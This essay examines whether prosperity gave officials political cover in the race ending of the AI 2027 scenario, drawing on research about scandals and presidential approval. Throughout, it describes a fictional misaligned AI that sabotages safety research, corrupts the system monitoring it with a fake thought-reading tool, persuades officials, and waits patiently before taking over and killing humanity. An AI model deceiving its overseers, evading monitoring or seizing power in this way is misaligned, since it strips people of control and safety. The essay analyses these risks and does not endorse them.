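# Prosperity as political cover in the race ending of AI 2027

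## What the race ending says about prosperity and public consent

*AI 2027* is a forecast of how superhuman artificial intelligence might arrive, told as a story with dated episodes. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, is a former OpenAI researcher who resigned over the company's approach to safety. He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) started from the present and asked what would happen next, period by period, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and began again, many times. They describe much of the result as guesswork and are substantially less certain about the years after 2026. In November 2025 they added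 a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and that their median dates were somewhat later. They pushed their forecast dates later that December, then moved back towards the original pace in April 2026.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is the leading American AI company, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival, a few months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers meant to give it. The company's safety team warns of this, and in October the Oversight Committee, made up of company and government representatives, must decide what to do. In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then builds Agent-5, a superintelligent successor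 that secretly serves it. In 2029 the United States and China replace Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which inherits both systems' hidden aims and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending the committee votes 6–4 the other way, researchers expose Agent-4 and shut it down, and a small group of people keeps control of the AIs that follow.

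In the race ending, the two years before the extinction are also the richest in history. A natural reading is that this wealth helps explain the extinction, because prosperity gave officials political cover to avoid hard questions without losing public support. Whether the story supports this reading depends a good deal on when its events happen.

### The public mood, 2026 to 2030

In *AI 2027*, prosperity comes early but at first does little to win public support. In late 2026 the stock market is up 30% on the year, yet 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap model that outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee, and investors put billions into firms that build on it. The public still thinks of AI as a plot by big technology companies to steal people's jobs. That month, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, 25% approve and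 15% are unsure, for a net approval of −35%.

The White House knows that AI is unpopular but believes it must press on or lose to China. In August, AI 2027 has officials "placate" the public with job training programmes and unemployment insurance, point to a historic stock market boom, and then focus entirely on the arms race. This seems to have little effect, at least on public opinion of the company. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland have OpenBrain's rating falling towards −40% in the same month.

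In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo on Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. A massive backlash follows, partly fueled by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and safety researchers, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The economic damage at this point is modest. AI 2027 puts unemployment only 1% higher than a year before and well within its historic range. AI is doing a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has created some new ones, and economists disagree about the net effect. So the public turns on OpenBrain because of a leaked memo, during a boom and before mass unemployment.

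The endings diverge from here. In the race ending, China offers large concessions in November in exchange for a pause, and most Americans favour going to the bargaining table. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop while it is winning. He agrees, and the race continues. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the mood by the holidays as one of "incredible optimism". Output is ballooning, politics has become friendlier, and every phone has impressive new apps.

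By mid-2028 many people are losing their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change so well that people are "happy to be replaced". Tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, politicians are unusually generous to those who have lost their livelihoods, and new medicines arrive weekly. By late 2029 most people either go through the motions of a job or live on a luxurious basic income. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and the Dow Jones has passed one million. Those who are still frightened can post angry messages that nobody heeds, but most turn to extraordinary new entertainment instead. In early 2030 Consensus-1 asks to expand its factories into areas where people live, and gets permission with little trouble.

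The turn between October and December is the least explained part of this sequence. A fifth of the country calls AI its worst problem, and about two months later the season is joyful. Growth speeds up, the new software is good, and OpenBrain tells the public that it has added safeguards. The race ending does not mention the subpoenas again. After October 2027 it cites no polls and gives no approval figures for OpenBrain or the President, only general descriptions of the public mood. It also gives no account of the presidential election of November 2028, which would have been the most obvious occasion for voters to give or withhold consent.

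### What the authors state and what readers infer

In the race ending, an AI gains power through successive grants, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give a reason for most of them. The table lists each reason beside the public's condition at the time.

| Date | Condition of the public | What the AI gains | Reason in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Backlash after the leak | Continued use of Agent-4 | DeepCent is two months behind; the evidence of misalignment is inconclusive |
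| November 2027 | Most favour talks with China | Autonomy for Agent-5 in products, lobbying and defence work | The chance to beat China; nothing bad has happened since the vote |
| December 2027 | "Incredible optimism" | Daily access to senior officials | Agent-5 proves its value to the administration |
| 2028 | Jobs vanish, support is generous | Release to the public, a military role, special economic zones | A favourable safety review; fear of Chinese weapons |
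| 2029 | Basic income, cures | Consensus-1 on all the main chips; new zones worldwide | A peace treaty; early investors have become trillionaires |
| Early 2030 | Comfort, growing pollution | Expansion into human areas | Trillions of dollars at stake; captured government and media |

Popular contentment is missing from the last column. AI 2027 describes it alongside the concessions but leaves readers to infer a connection. Money does appear in the last two rows of that column, but it belongs to investors. When the existing zones fill up in 2029, AI 2027 says that further zones are not a hard sell because early investors have grown so rich. This explanation concerns a small group with a stake in expansion, so it doesn't support the idea that a basic income made ordinary citizens compliant.

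Many readers infer a chain of five links: people gain materially, they credit whoever is in charge, they ask fewer questions because they are satisfied, officials feel less pressure, and officials therefore concede more to the AI. The chain is reasonable, and nothing in the story rules it out, but AI 2027 supports some links much better than others.

AI 2027 states the first link outright. It only hints at the second, when it remarks that people are happy to be replaced because the transition is so well managed. It gives the third more attention, but mostly attributes the decline of questioning to causes other than comfort. Warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes had come to nothing, so people discount the next ones. Safety researchers have predicted one disaster after another and become the butt of jokes, and some admit they were wrong. People who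 stay suspicious often soften after long talks with Agent-5, which AI 2027 describes as lovable and wise. None of this depends on prosperity, since failed predictions would discredit critics in a poor country too, and Agent-5 could charm people without an economic boom.

The chain is weakest at links four and five. In the race ending, no official gives way to the AI because voters have stopped complaining. Officials concede because they fear China, because the AI's advice is good (Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials), or because there is money in it. AI 2027 also never states that Agent-5 made people rich to keep them quiet. Readers may suspect it, since Agent-5's priority after securing a loyal successor is to gain autonomy and control, and generosity would serve that priority well. But a government with overflowing tax revenue might have been generous for ordinary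 reasons.

The boom also supplies labour for the takeover, an effect that fits none of the five links. In 2028 Wall Street invests trillions in the special economic zones, and displaced workers pour in for very high salaries and shares in the companies. They build the factories that build the robots. Their prosperity is payment for this work, which the takeover needs whether or not they approve of the takeover itself.

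### Whether contentment comes too late to matter

The order of events fits poorly with the view that prosperity enabled the takeover. In November 2027 the public is alarmed and a majority wants talks, but the President disregards them. Officials who can ignore an alarmed public without visible consequences do not need to keep it content. AI 2027 says December was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The AI economy, with new medicines every week and generous support for the unemployed, arrives in 2028, after the important decisions have gone the AI's way.

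Some of the boom comes before December 2027, which softens this conclusion. Stocks are soaring in August and output is ballooning by the holidays, so the mood is already cheerful in the last month of real choice. A reader could argue that this optimism closed off a second chance, in which the October backlash might have revived. AI 2027 does not describe such a chance, but it does not exclude one.

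The October vote is a second complication. Public pressure has no effect in November, but AI 2027 attributes the committee's vote in the slowdown ending to immense public pressure and the members' own fears. Both endings start from the same leak and the same backlash, and only two votes separate 6–4 for continuing from 6–4 for slowing down. With a margin that small, anything that calmed the public before October could have decided the vote, including a more generous response to job losses in August. The White House in the story tried a modest response, which failed. A more lavish one might have worked, and prosperity would then have enabled the takeover in the ordinary sense of the word.

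The third concerns force. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup but holds back, because people still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities, and could probably "pull the plug" if they tried. The robots that remove this advantage are built in 2028 and 2029, so for a year or more humanity could stop the AI but lacks the will to do so. The AI's caution is evidence that resistance would have mattered during this time, since an AI with nothing to fear would have no reason to wait. Comfort could plausibly have helped prevent that resistance.

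In the story, prosperity seems to have done little to win the AI its position, but it may have done a good deal to protect the AI while it was still vulnerable. Even that is uncertain, because so much else was protecting it. The system that monitored Agent-5 was completely subverted by mid-2028, and it is hard to see how even a curious and angry public could have discovered this.

### The same boom under a loyal AI

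In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the economy of October 2028 in almost the same words they use for mid-2028 in the race ending. People are again losing their jobs and "happy to be replaced", and growth, tax revenue and generosity follow in the same order. The only change is the AI's name, which is now Safer-4. Citizens in the two worlds would report the same experience, even though Safer-4's alignment training succeeded and it does roughly what its human overseers want, while Agent-5 intends to displace them.

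The slowdown ending gives a fuller account of how the public mood recovers, and money is not the main cause. After the October vote, Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, similar to those of the COVID years, while opinion turns further against AI. In March 2028 OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%, most people want AI to stop, and the Vice President, who is running for President, trails badly. In May both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. In July the United States and China announce a treaty that ends the danger of war. The American public starts to feel optimistic for the first time in years, and by September the Vice President leads by five points. AI 2027 attributes the change mainly to the treaty, the slower arms buildup and the government's release of more information, though the promise of a basic income may also have helped. The recovery comes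 before the paragraph about contented displaced workers.

Deliberate persuasion also plays a part. In May, OpenBrain releases a version of Safer-4 with instructions to improve public sentiment about AI, without telling the public. Those instructions come from the humans who end up winning. The recovery is hard to interpret even within the fiction, because a superhuman persuader's secret campaign is one of several causes. The campaign is also more explicit than anything in the race ending, where the persuasion of ordinary citizens stays in the background.

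In *AI 2027*, prosperity gives the powerful something close to political cover, more plainly in the hopeful ending than in the fatal race ending. In the hopeful ending, citizens at town halls in September ask who controls the AIs. The Vice President alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats but gives no details, while his opponent demands more information and wants Congress in charge. The public is "mostly mollified", and the Vice President wins easily in November. By 2029 everyone has enough, but inequality is soaring and a tiny circle of people controls the AIs. *AI 2027* compares the country to a poor state with giant oil fields, because almost all public revenue will come from taxing or nationalising the AI companies. Political scientists call a state that lives on such income, rather than on taxing its citizens, a rentier state. In this scenario humanity could drift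 into an "opium haze" of luxury and entertainment, and the AI's skill at public relations smooths over much possible dissent.

### Doubts about the scenario's public

AI 2027 anticipates the complaint that its AI wins people over too easily. Its note on persuasion does not claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and the story includes no such feats. Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, only very well. According to the note, the plot would hold even if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believed that the AI was trustworthy and had other things to worry about, such as the opposition party, the voters, jobs and China. In this explanation, the voters are one of the distractions that keep officials from examining the AI. This is nearly the reverse of the five-link chain, in which officials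 stop examining the AI because the voters have gone quiet.

Some readers who share the authors' alarm have the opposite complaint, that the public in the scenario's 2027 is too alert. They expect more confusion, with people making clever excuses for why AI will never amount to much, or why it will change nothing if it does, and failing to tell real demonstrations from fake ones. After a leak like the one in October, they think, serious commentators would call the newspaper hyperbolic, the company would deny everything, and other news would push the story aside. They also read the 20% figure as a sign that the vast majority still does not take AI seriously.

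That last inference is weak. Each person names the most important problem, so someone who answers "inflation" may be worried about AI too, and in the slowdown ending 20% is enough to put AI at the top of Gallup's list for the first time. The broader objection is harder to dismiss. If the public of 2027 is muddled and divided, prosperity has less organised pressure to relieve, and the takeover could go ahead even in a stagnant economy. The same readers doubt that societies change their minds quickly without some large event. That doubt applies with some force to the race ending, where the public swings from backlash to optimism in late 2027 without an event comparable to the treaty in the slowdown ending.

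They also expect many people to decide that AIs are persons who deserve freedom and rights. An early sign of this appears in the scenario in July 2027, when 10% of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI a close friend. Affection for AIs could produce public consent even without basic income or new medicines. If people had both affection and prosperity, it would be hard to tell which had produced their consent.

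### Inattention, and why quiet weeks mislead

A public can fail to hold the powerful to account by forgiving wrongdoing it knows about or by not looking for wrongdoing that is still hidden. The race ending mostly depicts the second failure. The one time the public learns of something alarming, in October 2027, it responds with fury despite the boom. In 2028 and 2029, people argue a lot about whether and how to share the new wealth, but they leave aside the question of whose side the AI is on. The expansion of 2030 is a partial exception, because the pollution and the factories are in plain view. AI 2027 says that this would have sparked resistance earlier, and it explains the lack of resistance by the money at stake and the capture of government and media.

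Sensible people can be inattentive. Kokotajlo and Lifland include a short imaginary exchange between a sceptic and a defender of the AIs, in which the defender says that the safety arguments look convincing and "nothing bad has happened so far". In 2029 nearly everyone reasons this way, and each week without treachery makes them more confident. This is a sound rule of thumb, and people trust bridges, airlines and babysitters on the same grounds. A small calculation, using illustrative numbers that do not come from the scenario, shows where it goes wrong.

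Suppose that a citizen starts out 30% confident that the AI is misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned AI would give itself away with a probability of 5% in any given week, and that an aligned one never does anything suspicious. A misaligned AI then gets through one week unnoticed with probability 0.95, and through 52 weeks with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself 52 times, which is about 0.07. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the new belief is

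(0.30 × 0.07) ÷ (0.30 × 0.07 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.03.

After six months of quiet, the citizen's suspicion has fallen from 30% to about 10%, and after a year of it, to about 3%. On these assumptions, the citizen is being rational in relaxing.

Now suppose that a misaligned AI would wait to act until it could not lose. Like an aligned AI, it would get through 52 quiet weeks with probability 1. The 0.07 in the formula becomes 1, and the citizen's belief stays at 0.30. The citizen would learn nothing from a year of good behaviour, or from ten. Consensus-1 is an AI of this kind, and it waits unusually long by human standards because waiting raises its chance of success.

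A careful citizen would not know which sort of misaligned AI to fear, and could split the 30% evenly between a clumsy one and a patient one that is clever enough to wait. After a quiet year, the clumsy half has nearly vanished and the total suspicion is about 19%. It can never fall below about 18%, because a patient AI would stay quiet too. Almost all the remaining danger therefore comes from a patient AI. The people of 2029 are right to conclude that they do not face a clumsy AI, but they forget that they could face a patient one.

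The same formula applies to cures and basic income. A loyal AI would provide these benefits, but so would a disloyal one that needed time and goodwill, as the near-identical paragraphs in the two endings illustrate. If the benefits are equally likely either way, they should not make a citizen any more confident that the AI means well. They may still make the citizen less willing to shut it down on a suspicion, since someone who lives well has more to lose.

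People in the story learned the truth about Agent-4 through an experiment, not by waiting. In September 2027, while Agent-4 was doing nothing dramatic, the older model in charge of testing it, Agent-3, found that copies of Agent-4 did better at some safety work when random noise was added to them, as though Agent-4 had been spending effort on sabotage. The human researchers learned of it only then, and they wrote the memo that later leaked. Such tests can distinguish a patient enemy from a friend if the enemy does not control them. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, that condition no longer holds by November 2027. Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system and built a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which returns accurate results in every trial case but reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

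## Presidents caught in scandals, in good times and bad

The "trade-off hypothesis" in political science is the idea that citizens overlook a leader's wrongdoing as long as they are doing well economically. Rosas and Manzetti (2015), in *Reassessing the Trade-off Hypothesis*, quote a news report that describes an implicit contract between Argentines and their leaders: "you give us jobs and consumption, and we tolerate your 'dirty' deals". The hypothesis matches the middle of the causal chain that many readers infer from AI 2027, in which people who gain materially credit those in charge and stop pressing them. Researchers have tested it mainly on presidents and after a scandal has broken, so most of the evidence concerns forgiveness of known wrongdoing, whereas the race ending mostly depicts inattention to hidden wrongdoing.

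### Latin American presidents, quarter by quarter

*Cushioning the Fall* (Carlin, Love and Martínez-Gallardo, 2014) is the most direct test of whether scandals lower a president's approval more in a bad economy than in a good one. It used data on 84 presidential administrations in 18 Latin American countries and found that scandals damaged approval only when inflation and unemployment were high.

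Carlin and colleagues measured presidential approval with opinion polls, most of them from private survey firms in each country. The firms worded their questions differently and polled at different intervals, so the raw percentages are hard to compare across countries. Some asked people to grade the president on a scale, and the researchers thought any choice of a passing grade would be arbitrary. As a check, they repeated the analysis on the eight countries with the longest records, each at least 63 quarters, and got the same results. They counted as scandals public accusations of embezzlement, bribery and similar misconduct by presidents and their associates. Unemployment figures were annual, so the researchers estimated each quarter by blending neighbouring years. The figure for early 1996, for example, is three-quarters of the 1995 rate plus one-quarter of the 1996 rate. This smooths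 over sudden job losses, so the estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest.

Their statistical model predicts approval in one quarter from approval in the quarter before, and from scandals, unemployment, inflation and growth in both quarters. It also allows for trade, the level of democracy and a new president's honeymoon. To find out whether the economy changes the damage from a scandal, the researchers added terms that multiply scandal by each economic measure. The journal misprinted the table of results, and the *Erratum to: Cushioning the Fall* (2015) gives the correct numbers. If inflation and growth are at their averages and U is the unemployment rate in per cent, a scandal directly changes the next quarter's approval by about

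6.7 − 0.72 × U percentage points.

This crosses zero at an unemployment rate of about 9.3%, close to the sample average of 9.6%. The table below shows three cases calculated from the corrected coefficients. It includes the effect in the quarter of the scandal, about 89% of which carries over to the next quarter.

| Unemployment | Approval in the quarter of the scandal | Approval one quarter later |
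|---|---|---|
| 4% | +0.3 points | +4.1 points |
| 9.6% | −0.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 15% | −0.8 points | −4.8 points |

The gain at 4% unemployment probably comes more from the model's straight-line form than from how voters behave. A line that fits real damage at high unemployment and no damage at moderate unemployment will rise above zero at the low end. Carlin and colleagues claim only that scandals do no harm in good times. The loss at 15% is fairly modest. A president could survive one drop of five points, though a run of scandals would add up.

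The evidence is weaker for inflation than for unemployment. In the full sample of 1,019 quarterly observations, ten extra points of inflation add only about half a point to the immediate damage, and even that estimate is borderline. Without Brazil, whose high inflation pulls up the sample average, the figure rises to about three and a half points. In a stricter version of the model, it again becomes too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

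Good Authority's *Corruption is not new to Brazil*, an essay for general readers by the same researchers, compares President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva with his successor and protégée, Dilma Rousseff. In 2005 investigators found that Lula's Workers' Party had been paying legislators for their support. Lula won re-election easily the next year, when Brazilians were optimistic about the economy. A decade later, investigators uncovered a kickback scheme involving the same party at the state oil company Petrobras. Both scandals reached senior politicians without directly implicating the president, and in both the money bought political favours. But under Rousseff the economy was shrinking and inflation had reached double digits. Her approval fell to 9 or 10%, and in April 2016 the lower house voted to impeach her. The comparison suggests that prosperity helped protect Lula, although the Petrobras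 scandal was larger and one that size might have hurt him too.

### Growth without jobs

Economic growth made no clear difference to how much a scandal hurt a president's approval. In the corrected table, the two terms that multiply scandal by growth are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and they have opposite signs. Carlin and colleagues also ran the model without unemployment and inflation, which might have absorbed the effect of growth. Growth then affected approval directly, but it still did not reduce the damage from a scandal.

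If American voters behaved like the Latin American voters in this study, the fast growth in the race ending would not help officials once a scandal broke, and the rising unemployment would make things worse for them.

Rosas and Manzetti suggest why growth might matter less to voters than jobs and prices. Inflation affects everyone who buys things, and high unemployment worries even people with jobs, because they can't easily find better ones. But the gains from growth can go to a few people. On this account, voters respond to the economy they experience at home, which gross domestic product measures poorly.

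The same reasoning limits the lesson for AI 2027, because growth in the race ending does reach households, through generous support and new medicines. A Latin American worker who lost a job in these decades usually lost most of the income too, so the studies cannot separate the effect of losing pay from that of losing work. The displaced workers of AI 2027 lose only the work. Many of them might not even appear in unemployment statistics, which normally leave out people who have stopped looking for a job. Growth was also far slower in the sample, averaging 0.38% a quarter, or about 1.5% a year, so the study cannot show how voters would treat a government that presided over the fastest growth in history.

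### Bribery victims, and voters in two countries

Rosas and Manzetti are less pessimistic about voters. They suspected that earlier studies exaggerated the trade-off by asking people how corrupt they thought their government was. Someone who dislikes the president for other reasons, such as rising prices, may also call the government corrupt. So they instead used 83 surveys from 2004 to 2012 that asked more than 141,000 people in 18 Latin American countries whether a public employee had tried to extract a bribe from them in the past year. In the average survey, about 6% said yes. Respondents also rated their president on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

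The victims gave presidents lower ratings even when growth was strong, prices were stable and jobs were plentiful. The gap was about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's views differ. Rosas and Manzetti conclude that Latin Americans do not excuse a president because times are good. That is a little too strong to cover every case, since about half of the surveys show no clear effect when analysed separately.

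They did find some support for a weaker trade-off, in which victims are always unhappy but more so in a bad economy. Moving from inflation of 2.7%, as in Panama in 2006, to 20.1%, as in Venezuela in 2008, increased victims' disapproval by slightly more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect of inflation disappeared when Rosas and Manzetti dropped the Venezuelan surveys. The estimate for unemployment hardly changed, but it was uncertain even with those surveys included. Growth made no difference to victims' disapproval, which Carlin and colleagues also found using different data.

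The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different wrongs. A person who had to bribe a clerk for a permit has suffered personally. Most people learn of a presidential scandal from the news and can decide how much to care. Prosperity seems to protect leaders better against anger over scandals than against anger over everyday bribery. The misconduct in AI 2027 is also remote, since citizens in 2028 have no personal experience of Agent-5's disloyalty.

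Surveys cannot fully establish that a good economy causes tolerance of corruption, because countries in recession differ from booming ones in many other ways. Marko Klašnja and Joshua Tucker (2013) avoided this problem with survey experiments in Sweden, where corruption is rare, and Moldova, where it is common. They described a hypothetical politician and randomly varied both the corruption and the state of the economy, so any difference in the answers had to come from the descriptions. Swedes punished corruption regardless of the economy, while Moldovans were willing to support a corrupt politician when economic conditions were good.

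Perhaps Moldovans assume that any replacement would also steal, so they choose on economic results alone, while Swedes can expect an honest alternative and lose nothing by insisting on one. But the two countries also differ in wealth and political history, which the experiments could not randomise. Corruption is also common in Brazil, but an experiment there by Matthew Winters and Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro found little willingness to excuse it in return for public services when the information about it was specific and accessible. Voters' tolerance of a corrupt but effective politician may depend as much on how clearly they know the facts as on how corrupt their country is.

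### Clinton in 1998 and Nixon in 1973–74

The best-known American examples seem to fit the trade-off hypothesis neatly. In January 1998 newspapers reported that President Bill Clinton had had an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, and might have lied about it under oath. His approval rose, peaking in December as the House impeached him for perjury and obstruction of justice. The Senate acquitted him two months later. The Watergate scandal began with a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters in 1972. Richard Nixon's approval collapsed during the scandal, and he resigned in August 1974. The figures below come from Gallup polls and official US statistics.

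| | Approval | Unemployment | Inflation over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon, January 1973 | 67% | 4.9% | 4% |
| Nixon, August 1973 | 31% | 4.8% | 7% |
| Nixon, August 1974 | 24% | 5.5% | 11% |
| Clinton, January 1998, before the news | 60% | 4.6% | 2% |
| Clinton, December 1998 | 73% | 4.4% | 2% |

Clinton governed in a boom, and Nixon left office in a recession with prices soaring. But Nixon had lost 36 of the 43 points by which his approval fell by early August 1973, before the Arab oil embargo of October and the start of the recession in November. Unemployment was then slightly lower than in January, and the economy grew by more than 5% over 1973 as a whole, so neither growth nor jobs saved him. Inflation was already climbing fast, and it may have cost him support alongside that summer's televised Senate hearings. Nixon's fall therefore fits the idea that prices matter better than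 the idea that growth does.

The boom can explain why Clinton's approval was high, but not easily why it rose by almost ten points within two weeks after the scandal broke, when the economy had hardly changed. The political scientist John Zaller argued at the time that the public was judging Clinton on peace, prosperity and moderate policies. Clinton promoted all three in his State of the Union address, six days after the story broke. Some people may also have rallied to him out of irritation with the press and his accusers.

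The two presidents were also accused of different things. Clinton had lied about a private affair, which many Americans thought was none of their business. Nixon had used his office against political opponents and then to obstruct the investigation, in part by trying to have the CIA stop the FBI's inquiry. Voters might still have punished him for that if the economy in 1973 had been as strong as it was under Clinton.

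Partisanship mattered too. Almost all Democrats stood by Clinton, and they tended to see his investigators as Republican partisans, while Nixon had lost about half of Republicans by the end. Party loyalty could produce the same pattern as prosperity, but it doesn't explain why so many Republicans deserted Nixon.

The evidence explains part of that. Nixon had recorded his own conversations, and when the Supreme Court forced him to hand over the tapes, even his defenders in Congress stopped defending him. But Clinton's accusers also had strong evidence. A laboratory matched his DNA to a stain on Lewinsky's dress, and he admitted the relationship in August 1998. People knew roughly what he had done, and his approval suffered no lasting damage, so his case is a clear example of forgiveness. The two men differed in too many ways to tell how much of that forgiveness was due to the economy.

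Clinton faced intense scrutiny even though the economy was strong. An independent counsel investigated him for years, the House impeached him, and the press covered the scandal heavily. In the race ending, by contrast, scrutiny fades soon after the October backlash.

### Whether leaders earn the protection

If a good economy shows that a leader is competent, voters who forgive some corruption might be making a sensible bargain, but they gain nothing by rewarding luck. In *Are Voters Rational?* (2002), the economist Justin Wolfers used elections for US state governors to test whether voters reward luck. Governors don't control the world price of oil, yet Wolfers found that voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect them when it rose and remove them when it fell. Voters in states whose economies swing strongly with the national economy made the same mistake with national booms and recessions.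 Voters did partly correct for luck by comparing their own state's economy with the country's.

Many South American countries depend on raw material exports and foreign capital, so their economies do well when commodity prices are high and US interest rates are low. No president in the region controls either. In *Presidential Success and the World Economy* (2016), Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco could predict presidents' popularity and re-election in these countries from those two conditions. The pattern was much weaker in Latin American countries less exposed to them. Lula governed during a commodity boom, and commodity prices were collapsing when Rousseff fell. If Campello and Zucco are right, Lula was protected partly by favorable world markets, and Rousseff lost that protection when conditions worsened.

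Other researchers think voters are harder to fool. Mark Kayser and Michael Peress (2012) argued that voters compare their country with others, rewarding governments for growth above the international average and mostly ignoring growth that all countries share. Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville later re-examined the question and found little sign of such comparisons. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg objected on more theoretical grounds. They argued that a shock outside a leader's control can still reveal how well the leader prepared for it or handled it, so even a perfectly rational voter might respond to a change in oil prices. Their argument makes it harder to conclude from evidence like Wolfers's that voters are irrational, but it does not rule that out.

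This dispute matters for the race ending because the AI boom is worldwide. Voters who compared countries would credit American officials only for doing better than China and other countries, so a shared boom would do little for their popularity. But the voters Wolfers describes would credit whoever was in office, even though the President in AI 2027 does little to produce the cures or the growth, which come mostly from Agent-5.

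### From unhappy voters to removal

In most presidential systems, removing an unpopular president requires the legislature to act. Pérez-Liñán (2009), in *Scandals and the Political Economy of Popular Outrage*, followed six Latin American presidents who faced impeachment crises. On average they took office with 64% approval and ended with 23%. Public anger fed mass protests, which encouraged legislators to start proceedings.

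*Impeachment or Backsliding*, a later essay by Pérez-Liñán (2018), describes what was common to the removals of eight presidents by Latin American legislatures between 1992 and 2016, through impeachment or a declaration that the president was unfit. In almost every case, huge crowds had demanded that the president go, usually after a major scandal and with an economic crisis looming. The presidents also lacked a "shield" of enough loyal legislators to block removal. Some never had one, and others lost it when their party split or their coalition broke up, as Rousseff's did.

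Growth matters more for whether presidents are removed from office than it did for their approval after scandals. Pérez-Liñán and John Polga-Hecimovich studied 19 countries from 1945 to 2010 and estimated the yearly risk that a president would lose office through a legal procedure or a military coup. Both risks were close to zero when the economy grew fast, but when it shrank by 8%, the risk was about 4% for legal removal and 6% for a coup. Street protests had a larger effect, with five major demonstrations in a year associated with a risk of about 7% for legal removal and 10% for a coup, compared with 1% and 2% without protests.

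This result does not contradict Carlin and colleagues. A growing economy can make removal less likely in general without making any particular scandal less harmful, and legislators may follow growth more closely than voters do. Applied to AI 2027, the two findings imply that rapid growth would make officials safer from removal, while mass unemployment could lead to protests that made them less safe. The race ending describes no mass protests after 2027, so growth protects its officials without that added risk.

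Legislators' treatment of a president can differ from what the public wants. In *Building a Legislative Shield*, Pérez-Liñán (2007) cites Colombia, where a partisan Congress protected a president despite good reasons for a thorough investigation. He contrasts this with the United States in 1998, where legislators pressed charges without public support for impeachment. In *A Two-Level Theory of Presidential Instability*, which covers 116 Latin American presidents over 28 years, he finds that strong support in Congress can neutralise popular protest. GIGA (2021), a German research institute, likewise describes presidents with majorities as protected even when they have probably done wrong. Officials with a loyal majority can therefore avoid hard questions whether the economy is good or bad.

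Some of the removals show how a bad economy leads to scrutiny. In Venezuela in 1993, politicians wanted to remove President Carlos Andrés Pérez because of an economic crisis and his unpopular reforms. They searched for legal grounds and eventually found $16 million unaccounted for in the Interior Ministry. If Venezuela had been prosperous, the money might well have gone unnoticed, which is much closer to the inattention in the race ending than anything in the approval data.

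### When an allegation becomes a scandal

In *Scandal Potential*, political scientist Brendan Nyhan asked why some allegations turn into scandals and others fade. He studied US presidential scandals week by week from 1977 to 2008. He counted a scandal as beginning when the *Washington Post* first ran a front-page story that used the word in the headline or in the reporter's own voice, and found 28. The *Post* was careful with the word, running almost 200 reports on Whitewater, a controversy over the Clintons' property dealings, before calling it a scandal.

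Nyhan argues that the opposition party and the press produce scandals together, since reporters need critics to quote and critics need coverage. Both have more reason to pursue an allegation when the opposition's supporters dislike the president, because those supporters are the keenest audience for it. His data support this. In autumn 2003, after the leak of CIA officer Valerie Plame's name, 16% of Democrats approved of President George W. Bush, and Nyhan's model gives a 52% weekly chance of a new scandal. With 80% approval among Democrats, Bush's peak after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the chance would have been 11%. The data cover only 28 scandals and a handful of presidents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. However, higher opposition approval was associated with more scandal coverage, which Nyhan attributes to popular presidents winning second terms, when the largest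 scandals tend to occur.

A president's overall approval did not reliably predict new scandals. To prevent them, prosperity has to make the president's opponents less hostile, and the boom of the 1990s did not do this for Clinton. AI 2027 describes politics as friendlier by the holidays of 2027, which on Nyhan's account would make scandals rarer.

Competing news also keeps scandals from starting. Nyhan measured how crowded the news was by the length of the first three items on the evening television bulletins. Busy weeks seemed to have slightly more scandals, but a large scandal itself fills the news, so he used hurricanes, plane crashes, celebrity deaths and other events that no president arranges. No new scandal began in any week with such an event. In a quiet week in March 1992, the *Post* first described the government's handling of loans to Iraq as a scandal. Nyhan estimates that news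 on the scale of Princess Diana's death would have cut the chance of a scandal that week from 10.5% to 3.6%.

The boom in AI 2027 could draw attention away from a scandal by crowding the news, even if nobody felt grateful or content. With new medicines every week, a robot economy and a peace treaty with China to cover, reporters would have few slow weeks in which to return to an old memo about Agent-4. Bad news would crowd out the memo just as well, so the protection would come from the volume of news rather than from how good it was.

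Some evidence suggests that the economy affects journalists directly. Nyhan cites work by Steven Clayman and colleagues, who found that reporters question presidents more aggressively when unemployment and interest rates are higher. Carlin, Love and Martínez-Gallardo write in Good Authority that journalists are more likely to dig for further dirt, or to investigate claims they had ignored, once a president is vulnerable. If reporters leave some misconduct alone in good times, it never enters a data set of scandals like theirs, and prosperity protects leaders more than the approval figures suggest. The scandals that do break in good times may also be more serious, which would make it more striking that they do so little damage.

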